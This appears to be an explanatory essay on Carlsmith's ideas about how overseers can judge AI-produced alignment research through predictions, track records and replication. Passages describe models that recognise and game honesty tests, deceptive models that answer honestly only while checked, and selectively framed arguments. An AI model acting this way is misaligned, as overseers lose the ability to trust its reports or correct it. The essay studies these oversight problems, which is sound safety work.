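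Selective arguments are a particular danger, because a defeasible argument (one that further facts can overturn) can be correct at every step and still omit the fact that would defeat it. An opposing model could supply that fact, but only if it had learned it. An overseer could also ask how the author chose which facts to include. Even a perfect estimator would apply only to precisely defined quantities, such as a count of primes or the average output of a known program, so it could not determine how much animal suffering matters.

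### Testing an explanation's predictions

If an overseer can't check an argument, they can look for other evidence about its conclusion. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can examine the text or the process that produced it, including who wrote it and how they work. He expects people to rely more on the process when they are less able to judge the text.

Some explanations also make predictions that an overseer can test. Carlsmith considers Einstein's theory of relativity a conceptual advance, but not conceptual research in his sense, because scientists could test its predictions. Some early theoretical work on AI safety has also become testable now that models are capable enough for the experiments.

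A successful prediction supports an explanation only if the prediction would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. Suppose someone claims that a training method makes models honest, and predicts that a trained model will pass a certain test. An honest model would pass 95 percent of the time. But the method may only teach models to recognize tests, and such a model might pass 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so a pass is very weak evidence of honesty. If the overseer disguises the test so well that the second kind of model passes only 10 percent of the time, the ratio rises to 9.5.

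The overseer should therefore choose the test, or at least get the prediction before anyone knows the result. Otherwise the author can pick predictions that would come true anyway, or revise the explanation to fit the result, as the entrepreneur did after two failed startups.

Tests on present models may miss problems that appear only in much more capable ones. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that aligning such systems probably involves very different problems from aligning the models of that time, and that a sudden change could make most lessons from those models useless. In ethics, we can test a prediction about how people will behave if they accept an argument, but the result won't show whether they were right to accept it.

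### The author's record

An overseer might instead trust a model that has usually been right about questions with known answers. This is sensible when the new question resembles the old ones. A model that has correctly solved thousands of chemistry problems is probably right about the next one, even if the overseer can't follow its reasoning. Carlsmith treats this as a question of generalization, meaning how well a model's behavior carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

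Wentworth has asked why anyone should expect success on easily checked tasks to carry over to judging whether a new AI system is safe. One reply is that developers can train a model to change its views in response to evidence as reasonable people do, and then let it reason for a long time. If it starts from sensible views and revises them well, it should reach roughly the same conclusions those people would have. But someone still has to judge which revisions are reasonable, and small errors could add up over a long chain of reasoning.

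A good record can also be misleading if the author was selected for it. If a company tests 1,000 models on ten yes-or-no forecasts and every model guesses at random, about one of them will get all ten right. The overseer needs to know how many models the company tried, or should test the winner again on new questions. When the overseer is judging long-range forecasts, nearly all of the author's record will consist of short-range ones, which may require different skills.

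A model that aims to deceive could also answer honestly as long as people can check its answers. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem, because such a model could distort the behavior people study to predict what it will do. He thinks people then need to be much better at checking the work itself, so he is more optimistic about getting safe experimental research from such models than safe conceptual research.

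Carlsmith proposes having models do large amounts of experimental alignment research first, then using the results to improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could, for example, test many oversight methods on questions with known answers and study models' internals on a much larger scale. He concedes that experiments on oversight are harder to run in philosophy and similar fields, where known answers are scarce. The method that works best on chemistry questions may not work best on ethics questions.

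People may make little use of a model's track record even when they have access to it. Landes and colleagues' results suggest that people decided whether to defer to a model's moral advice by judging each response separately rather than by considering the model's past performance.

### Replication

When a model reports the result of an experiment, other people can repeat the experiment. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes repeats of 100 published psychology experiments. Statistically significant results were reported in 97 percent of the original studies but found in only 36 percent of the repeats. Many of the original papers had presumably convinced their reviewers, so repeating the experiments revealed something that reading the papers had not.

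A successful replication is good evidence that the result was not a fluke or an invention, but much weaker evidence of what the result means. Even if ten laboratories confirm that a model passes an honesty test, the model may be passing because it recognizes the test rather than because it is honest.

An overseer can also try to replicate an argument by asking several people or models to work on the same question independently. Their agreement is the strongest evidence when they would have made different mistakes. Ten copies of one model may agree because they all learned the same error, and models from different companies may also share errors because they were trained on much of the same text.

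In ethics, researchers can repeat a survey and again find that most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend. The researchers then know more about what people believe, but someone who thinks those people are mistaken has no new reason to change their mind.
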